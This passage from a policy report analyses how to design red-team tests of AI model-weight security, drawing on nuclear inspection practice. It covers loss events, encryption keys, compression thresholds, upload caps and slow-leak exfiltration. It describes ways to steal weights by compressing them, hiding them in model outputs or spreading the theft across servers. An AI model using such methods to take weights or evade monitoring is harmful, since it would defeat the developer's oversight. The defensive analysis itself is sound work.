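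Three ineffective exercises out of 106 is just under 3%. But an inspection in those years normally included two exercises, so a plant had two chances to lose. The NRC carried out 53 inspections at power plants in the three years (the other two were at fuel facilities), so if the three losses happened at three different plants, nearly 6% of inspections included one. Lyman's range is about right as an average per plant, though at its lower end. It does not hold for every year, since the NRC recorded no ineffective exercises in 2020 or 2024, and never more than two in any year from 2018 to 2025. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* reported a similar figure for 2014, with one failure to protect a target set in 23 exercises.

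The fall from 47% to around 6% is too large to come from counting methods alone, and Lyman agrees that security has improved a lot. But the two figures come from different tests. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC assumed a larger attacking force, which made the exercises harder. In 2014 it also cut the number of exercises it led at each plant from three to two, which lowers the share of plants that lose at least once even if the guards are no better. If a government published pass rates for AI developers, it could not directly compare the rates from before and after a change to its red team.

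According to the NRC staff's background paper, force-on-force exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors can't readily see in security plans. In some exercises, for example, inspectors noticed that guards needed to improve how they moved and how they identified targets to avoid shooting each other.

### The case against the labels

On 3 February 2026 the agency's staff asked the commissioners to drop the grades. Their paper, the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), was part of a wider plan to cut the hours spent on security inspections by about half. A May 2025 executive order had directed the agency to reduce burdens on the industry. The staff estimated that dropping the grades would save only about two hours of documentation per case.

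Under the proposal, losing an exercise would no longer count as a deficiency or produce a finding by itself. Inspectors would still evaluate the guards and record what went wrong. The plant would enter the problems in its own corrective programme, and the NRC would check the corrections during routine inspections.

The staff gave two main reasons for dropping the labels, the first being that exercises are artificial. Guards and attackers have to stop for time-outs and pretend that walls have exploded, which can skew how well either side performs. That is true, but the NRC already had an indeterminate grade for exercises spoiled by artificial conditions, and had used it five times in 106 exercises. If time-outs were distorting more results than that, inspectors could have used the grade more often. The staff paper doesn't explain why this would not have been enough.

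The second reason for dropping the labels was that the staff thought "effective" and "ineffective" had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and led to disputes over how the NRC planned its scenarios. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that without the labels both sides would think more about what they could learn and less about whether "the good guys won".

This is the better argument. A plant that expects a grade has a reason to spend the weeks before the exercise arguing for an easier attack, and every concession makes the result less informative. An AI developer facing a public pass or fail would have the same reason to keep a vulnerable backup server out of scope. But the staff offered their experience as evidence and didn't count the disputes or show that plants with more at stake corrected less. The penalty also seems too mild to have caused so much trouble. A Green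 finding brought no further action once the plant had fixed the problem, so the trouble must have come mostly from the label itself and the repeat exercise.

The industry supported the change. In a September 2025 letter quoted in the staff paper, the Nuclear Energy Institute and its members welcomed a model that "emphasizes improvements to protective strategies rather than 'pass/fail' outcomes". The institute had gone further in July 2025, when it asked the NRC to stop leading exercises altogether and let the plants run them.

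The staff listed drawbacks of their own proposals. Without violations for lost exercises, people might think plants were less accountable for fixing what went wrong. The staff also proposed letting plants write the detailed scenarios, using targets, attack routes and attacker attributes that the NRC chose. They warned that the quality of these scenarios might vary and that the plants' role might make oversight look less independent. They also expected this to give disagreements over scenarios a new way to escalate. Ending such disagreements was one of the reasons for dropping the labels, so the reform may just move them to an earlier stage.

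The NRC needs a verdict less than a government testing an AI developer would, because it inspects every plant regularly, reviews corrections and can order a reactor to shut down. The voluntary exercises in the June memorandum on AI security come with no comparable powers. If a red team found a way to reach the weights and the developer was slow to fix it, a recorded failure might be the government's main means of pressure. Financial regulators have more experience with tests that produce findings instead of a grade, but they also supervise the banks they test.

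### What the commissioners approved

In *Staff Requirements* (2026), dated 2 April, the NRC's commissioners approved a new way of describing outcomes, meant "to be about learning and correcting any weaknesses", and gave plants a larger role in writing scenarios. They rejected the staff's request to return to two NRC exercises per inspection and kept the single exercise introduced in January.

The decision also goes beyond the staff's proposal. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC is to stop conducting exercises and instead observe one that the plant conducts. The staff have until June 2028 to present a plan for this. The NRC's short public summary, *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026), emphasises that the new programme will use about half the resources. It mentions the plants' role in developing scenarios but not the end of the grades.

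The NRC staff's background paper notes that the agency's three safeguards against conflicts of interest do not apply when it watches a plant's own exercise. Unless the 2028 plan replaces them, the plant could choose the attackers, supply the laser gear and write the attack. A report that lists only lessons, without a label, would then be hard to interpret, because a plant with few lessons might have good guards or might have staged an easy attack.

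Lyman objects mainly to the move to plant-run exercises. He calls it "legally dubious" because Congress wrote NRC-run exercises into law in 2005, and he points out that the staff had not offered it to the commissioners as an option. The industry had proposed something similar before September 2001. Captain David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the NRC's tests at the time, dismissed that version as "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman doesn't discuss the labels separately, and one could accept the staff's case against them and still agree with him that the NRC should keep running the attacks.

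He also criticises a proposed NRC rule that would change what counts as radiological sabotage. He says that under the rule, attackers could cause a meltdown as severe as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island without it counting as sabotage, as long as the projected doses to the public stayed within acceptable limits. The rule would change the event at the top of the logic tree from a condition of the plant to a dose. If the NRC applied the new definition to exercises, some attacks that used to count as defeating a plant would no longer count, even though the guards had not changed.

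### How far the change has gone

The NRC has carried out part of the decision. In April, Groom said the new approach to outcomes would start to take effect over the following few months. On 5 June the agency issued a new inspection procedure for force-on-force exercises (NRC, *Change Notice 26-026*, 2026). Five days later it reissued its general security inspection procedure (NRC, 2026). In the new version, the agency tells inspectors to focus on watching how guards perform, and describes a plant's own system for correcting problems as the main way the plant stays secure.

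The old grading chapter, with its definitions of effective, ineffective and indeterminate, was still in the manual almost five months after the vote against them. A table of contents that the NRC (2026) issued on 28 August lists the chapter's September 2025 version, with no revision since, although the agency had updated the neighbouring chapter on ordinary security findings in July. The list doesn't show whether inspectors were still using the definitions.

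As the NRC removes its grades for the defence, its staff want to introduce a points system for the attack. The system, based on one the Energy Department uses, would cap how many features of the design basis threat the NRC can combine in one scenario. The staff argue that this would keep attacks challenging but reasonable for a private guard force, though they acknowledge that people might think the exercises no longer test the full threat. The industry is writing the first version, which the staff expected in February 2026. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) still described it as a "planned submittal" ahead of a closed meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute on 22 April.

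The staff also plan to stop physically testing some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as crawling in through narrow unguarded openings. Inspectors would assess these tactics on paper or during other inspections. The exercise would therefore not include an attacker who specialised in such openings, even though that attacker would be part of the threat.

The NRC (2026) sent Congress its 2025 results on 16 June, sorted into the old grades, which still applied that year. The staff expect later reports to need a new format because there will be no formal outcomes to count. Anyone tracking whether plants are getting better at stopping an attack will then have to rely on descriptions of weaknesses, and the NRC keeps most of those details secret.

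## Reaching the weights or removing them: which event counts as loss

An attacker who reaches a reactor's pumps with explosives can destroy them on the spot, so the NRC could grade an exercise by what the attackers reached. But a thief who reaches a model's weights usually still has to get them out, so the organisers of a weight theft test have to choose which point in the attack counts as the loss.

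### Five possible loss events

Most thefts over a network pass through the same five points in roughly the same order. At the last point, the attacker has a usable copy, which is the smallest amount of weight data needed to run a model close in ability to the original.

| Loss event | What the red team has to show | When it happened in the sample exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to the network that holds the weights | That it ran a command on a machine in that network | Hour 0, if the weights were on the first network the team entered |
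| Ability to read the files | A successful read of the stored weight files | Hour 50 |
| Possession of decrypted weights | The correct values at positions the organisers pick | Hour 50, if the team could read the weights unencrypted |
| Start of export | Weight data, or dummy data in its place, on an outside machine | Hour 52 |
| A usable copy outside | Enough data outside to run the model, and any key it needs | Undecided, with 54% of the file outside at hour 58 |

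Under an entry rule, a developer gets credit only for its outer defences. File permissions, encryption and limits on outgoing traffic don't affect the score, because the test ends before the red team reaches them. This conflicts with the usual advice on building such systems. RAND tells developers at SL3 to assume that attackers will have unexpected access, and asks for two independent layers of security. A developer could follow that advice, stop the red team at the inner layer and still fail the test.

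If loss means being able to read the weight files, the test also covers logins, permissions and approval rules. "Read" needs a careful definition. A team that opens an encrypted file without its key has only meaningless data, and counting that as loss would fail a developer whose encryption had worked. Staff may also use the weights through software that runs the model but makes copying them difficult, as RAND recommends from SL3 upwards. Reaching that software doesn't by itself let a team read the weights.

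Organisers can check whether the team has decrypted weights without letting a copy leave. Once the team reports that it has them, the organisers pick 1,000 random positions in the file and ask for the values there. Someone with only the encrypted file can't answer. This check gives the developer credit for managing its keys well but none for its defences against export, so it could fail a developer whose limits on outgoing traffic would have stopped the weights from leaving.

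A rule that counts the start of export as loss tests whether the developer blocks weight data completely. It is too harsh on a developer that relies on a slow connection to limit theft, because some data will always get through. It can also be too lenient, because the developer would pass even if the attacking team had full control of the weights when its time ran out but had not begun to export them.

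Counting a loss only when the attack team has a usable copy gives credit for every defence, including staff who notice the export and cut it off. It also comes closest to the harm most people have in mind. But it is the rule a developer can most easily pass by luck, since the team's connection may drop or the exercise may end an hour too soon. It also misses attackers who don't need a copy because they control the developer's servers and could run the model there, without its safeguards, until somebody noticed.

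### One copy is enough

Applied to copies of the weights, the NRC's every-component rule would be badly wrong, and a simple calculation shows by how much.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into each of three stores, and the three attempts are independent. If he needs all three, as with the components of a reactor's target set, he succeeds 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. If each store holds a full copy of the weights, he needs only one. He fails at all three 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time, so he succeeds 27.1% of the time, which is 271 times as often even though each store is just as well protected.

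Real stores are rarely independent, because the same administrators often run them. If a single login opens all three and there is no other way in, an attacker gets into either all of them or none, and both figures become 10%. Shared administration therefore greatly weakens protection against an attacker who needs all three stores, but matters much less when he needs only one copy.

The least protected copy of the weights matters most. If a developer has two well-guarded stores, each with a 1% chance of being breached, and a forgotten copy on a research server with a 20% chance, an attacker gets the weights about 22% of the time. Deleting the forgotten copy cuts that to 2%, while perfectly securing the other two cuts it only to 20%. RAND expects researchers to make untracked copies, and under its SL2 benchmark developers should either prevent this or regularly search the network for them.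 An exercise confined to the two well-guarded stores would test only the 2% risk and miss the 20% risk from the forgotten copy. Unless the organisers want to test a particular store, they should let the red team look for copies that the developer hasn't listed.

A thief can also combine partial thefts, which the US Department of Energy (DOE) calls roll-up. DOE grades the government's own nuclear material from Category I, which needs the most protection, down to Category IV. If a site held enough material in total, a DOE order (1988) required it to analyse whether someone could collect a Category I quantity by stealing Category II quantities from several places. DOE's *Physical Protection Program* (2021) required a site that had ruled out roll-up to keep the measures that made it impossible or protect the material at the higher level.

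An attack team could take the first half of the weights file from one server and the second half from a backup, getting the whole file without taking a full copy from either. Organisers should therefore add up what the team took from all the stores, counting each part of the file only once even if the team took it twice.

The same arithmetic helps a developer that splits one file among three stores and keeps no full copy anywhere. The thief then needs all three pieces, and his odds fall back to 0.1%. But the pieces have to be on connected machines whenever the model runs.

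### Encryption and its keys

Encryption is a more practical way to make the thief need two things, because an encrypted file is useless without its key. With three full copies, he has to break into one of the stores and also into the system that holds the key. If that system also has a 10% chance of being breached, his chance of success drops from 27.1% to 2.7%. This works only if the two are separate. If the login that reads the file can also request the key, his chance returns to 27.1%.

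RAND's requirements for keys become stricter as the levels rise. At SL2, developers keep all keys in a dedicated management system, and nobody can use one without authenticating. At SL5, they also give up any alternative way of retrieving a key, because a thief could use it too. The draft SL5 standard requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights or their keys. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing this by dividing the secret between the two people, so that an attacker would have to recruit or impersonate both.

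A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, far smaller than the file it protects. If outgoing traffic were capped at 0.25 megabits per second, the sample exercise's terabyte would take a year to send out, but the key would take about a thousandth of a second. Organisers who measure only the volume of outgoing data would miss the key.

The thief can also steal the encrypted file and the key in either order. If he takes the file first, he can store it until he has a chance to steal the key. Switching to a new key doesn't protect the stolen copy, because the old key still decrypts it. The developer would have to destroy every copy of the old key before the thief got one. If a red team exports the encrypted file but fails to get the key, the weights are not yet lost, but stealing the key would be enough to lose them.

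Encrypting stored files also leaves a gap, because chips have to decrypt the weights to compute with them. On an ordinary server the decrypted numbers are in memory, where someone who controls the machine can read them without ever touching the key. In the notation of the reactor's logic tree:

> readable weights = (encrypted file AND key) OR decrypted weights in memory

Developers can protect the memory with confidential computing, in which the hardware sets aside an area that even the machine's operating system and administrators can't read. In the design that the chip maker NVIDIA describes, the model reaches the server encrypted. A separate key broker releases the decryption key into the protected memory only after the hardware proves cryptographically that this area is secure, a step called remote attestation. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists unencrypted weights, the model's keys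 and decrypted memory among the things the server operator should never have, even though the operator controls the host machine, its storage and its network.

This would make an administrator's login, like the one in the sample exercise, much less useful. The team would control a machine that handles only encrypted data, and would still have to defeat the chip's protection or trick the key broker. The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, but RAND judged that it was not yet ready for production.

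Hardware makers now sell chips with memory protection, but Thiergart and colleagues found gaps between these commercial chips and what SL5 needs. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory protection depends partly on the server's main processor, so an attacker who defeats the processor's safeguards also weakens the AI chip's. Manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. Current designs also don't prevent composition attacks, in which someone combines several permitted operations to get data out. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights from patterns in the encrypted data.

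Organisers should not assume that the weights are out of reach just because a developer has switched on confidential computing. Asking the red team for decrypted weights tests the protection directly.

### Denial and containment at nuclear sites

The Energy Department has long had to decide whether an intruder who reaches nuclear material has already won. DOE's *CRD for Physical Protection of Safeguards and Security* (1997), a draft manual for the contractors who run its sites, sets different requirements for different material. A denial strategy requires the site to keep intruders from getting access to the material, while a containment strategy requires it to keep them from removing it.

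The draft requires denial when access to the material would create an unacceptable risk that someone could steal a Category I quantity. It also justifies denial by the risk that an intruder could, without leaving the site, set off a detonation, spread radioactive material, credibly threaten to do either, or assemble an improvised nuclear device. Guards waiting at the gate would be too late to stop him. Containment applies to material of Category II or above that a thief could accumulate into a Category I quantity. If both strategies fail, the guards have to recapture the material or pursue the thief.

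DOE kept these distinctions for years after the draft. A manual for its guard forces required response plans to cover containment, denial, recapture, recovery and pursuit, and to support stopping attackers before they completed their task. A standard from DOE (2003) listed recapture and pursuit "should containment fail" among the subjects to discuss.

DOE's current order, *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), gives sites more freedom. Approved on 5 August, it has contractors develop their own physical protection strategies, which a federal official must approve as part of the site's security plan. It still requires sites to consider roll-up and to ensure that nobody removes special nuclear material without approval or timely detection. The order replaced several earlier ones, including one on guard forces whose doctrine still emphasised denial and recovery, according to *10 CFR 73.37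 vs. DOE CRDs* (2026), a comparison by PHMSA, the US agency that regulates hazardous shipments. Contractors remain bound by the old requirements until their contracts change.

The strategy affects what a test should count as failure. Under DOE's *Protection Program Operations* (2016), an order since cancelled, the department's independent testers used staged attacks to assess whether a site's strategy was adequate and whether its guards carried out their response plan. An intruder who reached the material would have defeated a denial strategy, but under containment the guards would still have had a chance to stop him.

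The same reasoning applies to weights. If the main fear is that another country will run the model in its own data centres, containment may be enough, because the thief has to remove the weights. If an intruder could do serious harm by running or altering the model on the developer's own chips, the developer needs denial. Recapture has no real equivalent for weights, because seizing one stolen copy doesn't show that it was the only one.

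Weights are also information, which someone can compromise without removing anything. Under its 2026 order, DOE classes a security incident as a violation if loss or compromise occurred "or is suspected", whether the asset is material or information. A breach of procedure that could have led to loss or compromise but didn't is an infraction. Acting on suspicion makes particular sense for a secret document, because anyone who reads it may remember it.

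Seeing the weights is less final than seeing a secret document, because nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers. RAND notes that an engineer could carry a model's architecture out in their head, which is one reason it concentrated on the weights. But a theft of weights is harder to discover than a theft of plutonium. The department's sites take regular inventories to find missing material, and an inventory of weight files would show everything still in place after a thief had copied them.

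### Whether access alone should count

The best reason to count access as loss is that a red team can test only a few ways to remove the weights, and if defenders block one, the organisers still know little about the others. In the sample exercise, the export set off an alert after three hours. At 10 megabits per second instead of 200, it would have taken a little over nine days but might not have set off an alert. A patient thief could try that, or bribe somebody to carry out a disk. Even the draft SL5 standard has staff use encrypted disks or similar media for large transfers between its most secure areas.

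An access rule is also safer, because the team can prove it has reached the decrypted weights without having to export them. It is easier to apply too, because the organisers don't have to guess whether a thief would have removed the weights given another week.

Insiders are the biggest problem for a rule that counts reaching the weights as loss. A test of an SL3 claim has to include an insider, and if his job already gives him access to the weights, the developer loses before the test begins. Developers can reduce the number of people with access, but they can't easily bring it to zero. Some experts RAND interviewed wanted to limit authorised access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought that limit unnecessary or unworkable. For an insider, the loss event has to be something his job doesn't allow, such as copying the weights out of the software he uses to run the model.

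The other objection is that an access rule gives developers no credit for making the weights hard to remove. For SL5, RAND wants storage that would stop even people with approved access from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Thiergart and colleagues rely on their hardware cap on outgoing data, which works only if the model is much larger than the results that have to leave. Under an access rule, if attackers reached the weights, a developer with these defenses would get the same verdict as one whose server had an unrestricted connection.

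RAND's experts disagreed about whether such caps work. Some thought that limiting the output of systems with access to the weights was extremely useful and cost little, while others thought it was ineffective and would badly hamper legitimate work. An exercise can help settle this only if it continues past the point of access and includes the export.

The organisers should therefore check whether the exit is a separate barrier. If the login that gives access to the weights can also switch off the limit on outgoing traffic, an attacker who has it needs nothing more, and access should count as the loss. If hardware enforces the limit and no login can raise it, removing the weights is still hard, and the exercise should continue until the attacker has tried it. The exception is a model that could do serious damage from inside the developer's own data centre, where access should count as the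 loss however good the exits are, for the same reason that the Energy Department required denial.

Under an access rule, the developer in the sample exercise lost at hour 50. The attack team began exporting the weights only two hours later, which suggests that getting them out was not much of a separate barrier and that the verdict is fair. Under a removal rule, the organisers can't grade the exercise until they decide whether the 540 gigabytes that left were enough of the file to count as a loss.

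## How much data must leave before the weights count as stolen

Whether 540 gigabytes is enough depends on how small a usable copy can be. A weight file's size is the number of weights multiplied by the storage each one takes, and the export time is that size divided by the outbound rate. At one byte per weight, exporting the sample exercise's file would have taken 11.1 hours. The red team had six hours, so the developer passes if the organisers require the whole file.

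But a model can run on less precise weights. One byte is 8 bits. If the team had first rounded every weight to 4 bits, the file would have shrunk to 500 gigabytes. The export would have taken just under 5.6 hours and finished about 27 minutes before the defenders cut the connection, so the developer would have failed.

This calculation assumes that the attacker can compress the file before sending it, which takes time and computing power inside the developer's systems. That is reasonable, because the sample team could read the weights for two hours before it began the export, and servers that run large models have plenty of computing power. The attacker may not even need to compress the file. Developers commonly serve models at a half or a quarter of their original size, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, and since the original usually takes 16 bits per weight,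 a 4-bit copy may already be on a server. The team exported 540 gigabytes, or 4.32 bits per weight, so it had time to send any copy at or below that precision.

### How far weights compress

Most compression research aims to make models cheaper to run, so the compressed version has to work quickly as it is. A thief can compress the weights much more heavily, because they can unpack the file after the theft and repair the damage with further training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Davis Brown, Juan-Pablo Rivera, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika tested how far this compression can go. They compressed two small open models from the Qwen2 family, retrained them briefly and gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

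The last two columns of the table apply the same precision to the sample exercise's model.

| Model tested | Bits per weight | MMLU score (original) | Size of the sample file | Export would end at hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 55.5 (56.5) | 254 GB | 54.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 54.9 (56.5) | 144 GB | 53.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 48.4 (56.5) | 73 GB | 52.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 65.5 (70.5) | 376 GB | 56.2 |
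| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 61.2 (70.5) | 283 GB | 55.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 48.5 (70.5) | 188 GB | 54.1 |

All six copies would have been out before the cut at hour 58, and four of them before the alert at hour 55.

The researchers emphasise the 1.15-bit result because the model lost only 1.6 points on the exam. They call this 16-fold compression, though 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The exam score also understates the damage to the copy. On ordinary web text, the probability it assigned to the correct next token fell by about a third on average, compared with about 5% for the 2.03-bit copy.

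The larger model did worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits, about half of its margin over guessing. But the researchers gave it only 50 million tokens of repair training, against 1 billion for the smaller model, so the comparison doesn't show whether larger models suffer more. Even 1 billion tokens is only about 0.01% of what Qwen2 was originally trained on, and a government that stole a frontier model could pay for far more repair training.

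The paper's most alarming figure is a 160-fold compression of Llama-3-70B, to 0.1 bits per weight. At that precision the sample file would be 12.5 gigabytes and would take about eight minutes to transfer out. The researchers judged this compression by how closely the unpacked weights matched the originals. They lacked the resources to test what the model could still do, so the figure is a reason for caution but a poor basis for a threshold.

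All of these models are small and date from 2024, and MMLU questions are much easier than the work current models do. A model that works alone for a day has many more chances to go wrong through small errors than one that picks one of four answers. The losses on day-long work could therefore be larger than the table suggests.

Developers could also train their models to resist compression. Brown and his colleagues tried this and made a small model 3 to 10% harder to compress. That would add at most ten minutes to the export of a 144-gigabyte copy.

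Test organisers could borrow the definition of success in an appendix to the paper. The attacker must end up with a model that performs above a set level, and must use less than a set fraction of the original training compute on compression and repair. Without the second condition, a thief who did most of the training himself would count as having stolen the model. The paper doesn't specify either threshold.

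To set the threshold, the organisers could have the developer's own model compressed to several sizes inside the developer's systems, then test each version on the abilities that worry them. The threshold would be the size of the smallest version that still passes. Someone other than the developer should choose it, because a higher threshold makes the developer's defence easier. For the sample exercise, the organisers could justify a threshold of about 500 gigabytes at most, since 4-bit models are in ordinary use, and a cautious organiser would set it well below that.

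### Whether part of a model is worth anything

The percentage of the file that left is a bad measure of the loss, because the sample team's 540 gigabytes could hold about half the model or all of it. If the team sent the original file in order, it has roughly the first half of the network's layers, which can't produce an answer because a model passes every input through all its layers in turn. If it sent a 4-bit copy, which takes up 500 gigabytes, it has the whole model.

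One result from Brown and his colleagues gives some support to their assumption that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. They gave the same repair training to a network with random weights, and it scored no better than guessing. A little training evidently can't replace weights that a thief doesn't have. The result doesn't show how much half a real model is worth to someone with a large budget, who might use it to save part of the cost of training the rest. Half the weights may also reveal much of the architecture.

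Organisers can reasonably decide that an incomplete copy of the weights isn't yet a loss, but they should record exactly which data left so that they can add it to anything the team takes next.

### Thresholds for nuclear material

Nuclear regulators have had to choose a similar number. The US threshold is the formula quantity, which the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, defines as 5,000 grams or more by this calculation:

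> grams = uranium-235 + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium)

Five kilograms of uranium-235 or 2 kilograms of plutonium therefore reach the threshold. A mixture of 3 kilograms of uranium-235 and 0.8 kilograms of plutonium also reaches it, because 3,000 + 2.5 × 800 = 5,000.

The formula counts some materials more heavily than others instead of just adding up their mass. A rule for model weights could do the same by scoring data by how much of a usable copy it supplies. A gigabyte from a 4-bit copy would count twice as much as a gigabyte from the 8-bit original, because it contains twice as many weights.

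The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, uses a higher threshold called the significant quantity, the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* gives the current values as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These are four and five times the US figures. The US formula quantity determines how strongly a site must guard its material, while the significant quantity sets the amount IAEA inspections aim to detect. The IAEA's figure also allows for material lost in manufacturing.

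Some critics think the IAEA's values are far too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites an earlier report for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that proposed cutting them by a factor of about eight, which would put the threshold for plutonium at around 1 kilogram. If the critics are right, inspectors could truthfully report that no significant quantity was missing even though someone had taken enough for a bomb.

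A test that counts the weights as stolen only when the full file leaves has the same flaw, by a similar factor, because the sample file is seven times the size of its 1.15-bit copy. The IAEA's wording is a good model even if its numbers are wrong, because it sets the threshold at the point where the danger can no longer be ruled out. For weights, that would be the smallest amount of data that might plausibly let an attacker run the model, even if nobody has yet shown that it can be done.

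### Why a random dummy file gives the wrong answer

Organisers who don't want real weights to leave the building may give the red team a dummy file of the same size. The easiest one to make is filled with random data, but random data can't be compressed. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), a paper on compressing model-written text, explains why using the source coding theorem: on average, no method can store data in fewer bits than its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. Every bit of a random file is unpredictable, so the entropy of a 1,000-gigabyte file is the full 1,000 gigabytes.

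Real weights can be shrunk this much because a thief can accept approximate values. A red team that has to deliver an exact copy of a random file can't shrink it that way. In the sample exercise, the team would need the full 11.1 hours and the developer would pass, even though a thief could have taken the real weights in half the time.

The simplest remedy is to make the random dummy file smaller. If the organisers decide that a 4-bit copy is usable, it should be 500 gigabytes, and if they settle on 1.15 bits, it should be 144 gigabytes. The team then has to move as much data as a thief who has already compressed the weights.

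A published open-weight model of similar size would be a more realistic stand-in than a random file. The team could compress the model in any way, and the organisers could run whatever arrived and test its abilities. This would also be fairer to a developer whose monitoring recognises weight files by their structure, since a random file looks much like ordinary encrypted traffic. But the grade would partly depend on the team's skill at compression. An intelligence agency might be better at it, so the organisers would still need a threshold that doesn't depend on this team's results.

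### Limits on outgoing data

Because model weights are large, developers can protect them by capping how much data leaves the servers that hold them. Rinberg and colleagues point out that if only 10 gigabytes can leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than that over the network by any method. In 2024, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, proposed a cap low enough to protect the weights even from an attacker who had completely taken over the servers. Redwood argued that such limits are relatively simple to enforce. Even if a strict cap proved unworkable, a looser one would force the attacker to control a large share of the outgoing traffic.

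Customers need the same connection that a thief would use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives the example of a 1-terabyte model on a service that sends out about 1 terabyte of data a day. A cap on outgoing data that lets the service work would also let a thief take the whole file in about a day, if the thief could use all of the traffic.

Compressing the customers' answers would allow a lower cap. Rinberg and colleagues shrank chatbot text to about a tenth of its size without losing a word, using a small language model adapted to the topic. But a thief who shrinks the weights sevenfold cancels most of that gain. Rinberg and colleagues also tested a much tighter limit, in which a strong model only answers ten yes-or-no questions from a weaker one. On harder tests, this let the weaker model solve 7 to 38% of the problems that only stronger models had solved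 before. That is impressive for 10 bits, but few customers would accept it as a replacement for the strong model.

SL4 is the lowest level at which RAND lists hardware-enforced limits on output. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a version already in use, which the company called preliminary and experimental. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time to make it very difficult for an attacker to remove the weights unnoticed. It also reported that setting limits had forced its staff to work out what data was leaving their systems and why, which was a benefit whatever the rate. The company published no figure for the rate, so an outsider can't calculate how long a theft would take.

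The delay from a cap equals the size of the smallest usable copy divided by the permitted rate. A cap of 0.25 megabits per second would hold back the sample exercise's full file for a year, but a 1.15-bit copy could leave in about 53 days. To hold that copy back for a year, the developer would have to cut the rate to about 0.036 megabits per second. Thiergart and colleagues want limits "calibrated based on model size" in their draft SL5 standard. If developers took that to mean the size of the file on disk, their caps would be several times too loose.

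Caps this low restrict how a model can be used and trained. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the protected network, or by sending out only aggregated results. They acknowledge that training one model across several sites might become infeasible, because the sites have to exchange so much data. They raise the idea of carrying each day's updates between sites on encrypted disks.

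### Stolen disks and slow leaks

A rule that counts only bytes sent over the network would miss somebody who walks out with one of those disks. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* deliberately excludes this kind of theft by assuming that the attacker isn't an insider and can't plug in a USB drive. Real attackers aren't limited in this way, and Anthropic lists breaking into offices to steal devices among the attacks it prepared for. Compression also makes the weights easier to carry out, because 144 gigabytes fits on many phones.

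Tighter network limits may make stealing the weights on a disk more attractive, since more legitimate transfers then have to go by disk. Organisers should therefore apply the same threshold to every way data can leave the building and let the team try to remove a disk holding the dummy file.

A slow leak is harder to test. Moving 144 gigabytes over six months takes an average of only 73 kilobits per second, slightly more than an old dial-up modem could carry. A team leaking at that rate would move about 11 gigabytes in a two-week exercise, far below any sensible threshold. The developer would pass, even though the same leak would deliver a whole model in six months.

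Brown and his colleagues calculate how long an attacker would need to steal a model's weights by hiding them in answers to fake customer accounts. Their example assumes 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, 200,000 fake accounts, and a tenth of the output available for hidden data. If customers receive only text, their formula gives 6,000 days for the full file, or more than 16 years. Compressing the file 32-fold reduces this to about 188 days.

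They also assume a 0.1% chance each day that the defenders notice, which gives the attacker about a 0.2% chance of getting the uncompressed file out undetected and an 83% chance with the compressed one. The real detection rate could be very different, and the small model in their tests could not be compressed 32-fold without a clear loss of ability. Still, compression can make an otherwise impractical leak practical.

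Checking a model's output would slow the theft of weights hidden in its answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, a separate server reruns the model's answers with the same random seed and flags words that the model was very unlikely to have produced. For a 30-billion-parameter model, this limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. But if the thief first compressed the model to 1.15 bits per weight, 200 days would shrink to 29.

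The same paper describes a fast leak that a badly written rule would also miss. An attacker who controls 10,000 servers could take a ten-thousandth of the weights from each, which is only 100 megabytes per server for the sample file. The organisers have to add up the data taken from all the servers, as with thefts from several stores.

Detecting a slow leak also requires adding up the outgoing data over time. Repeated copying doesn't show up in an inventory, as a series of small thefts of nuclear material can, so the only evidence is in the records of outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues include accounting for outgoing data among their additional measures, and the possibility of a slow leak is a strong reason to keep those records for as long as the model is worth stealing.

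Developers might regularly change the stored numbers, without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen weeks apart no longer fit together. Brown and his colleagues tested this defence and found that an attacker could largely undo it for a single layer, though reassembling a whole model was much harder. Organisers therefore shouldn't reset the count of stolen data each time the numbers change.

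No exercise can run for as long as a patient thief could keep taking data. But the organisers can measure the fastest rate at which the team moved data without setting off an alert, and work out when the team would have reached the threshold. In the two-week example, the report would record 11 gigabytes taken and project that the weights would be lost after six months, assuming the defenders kept missing the leak.

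## Detection and containment times when data cannot be recovered

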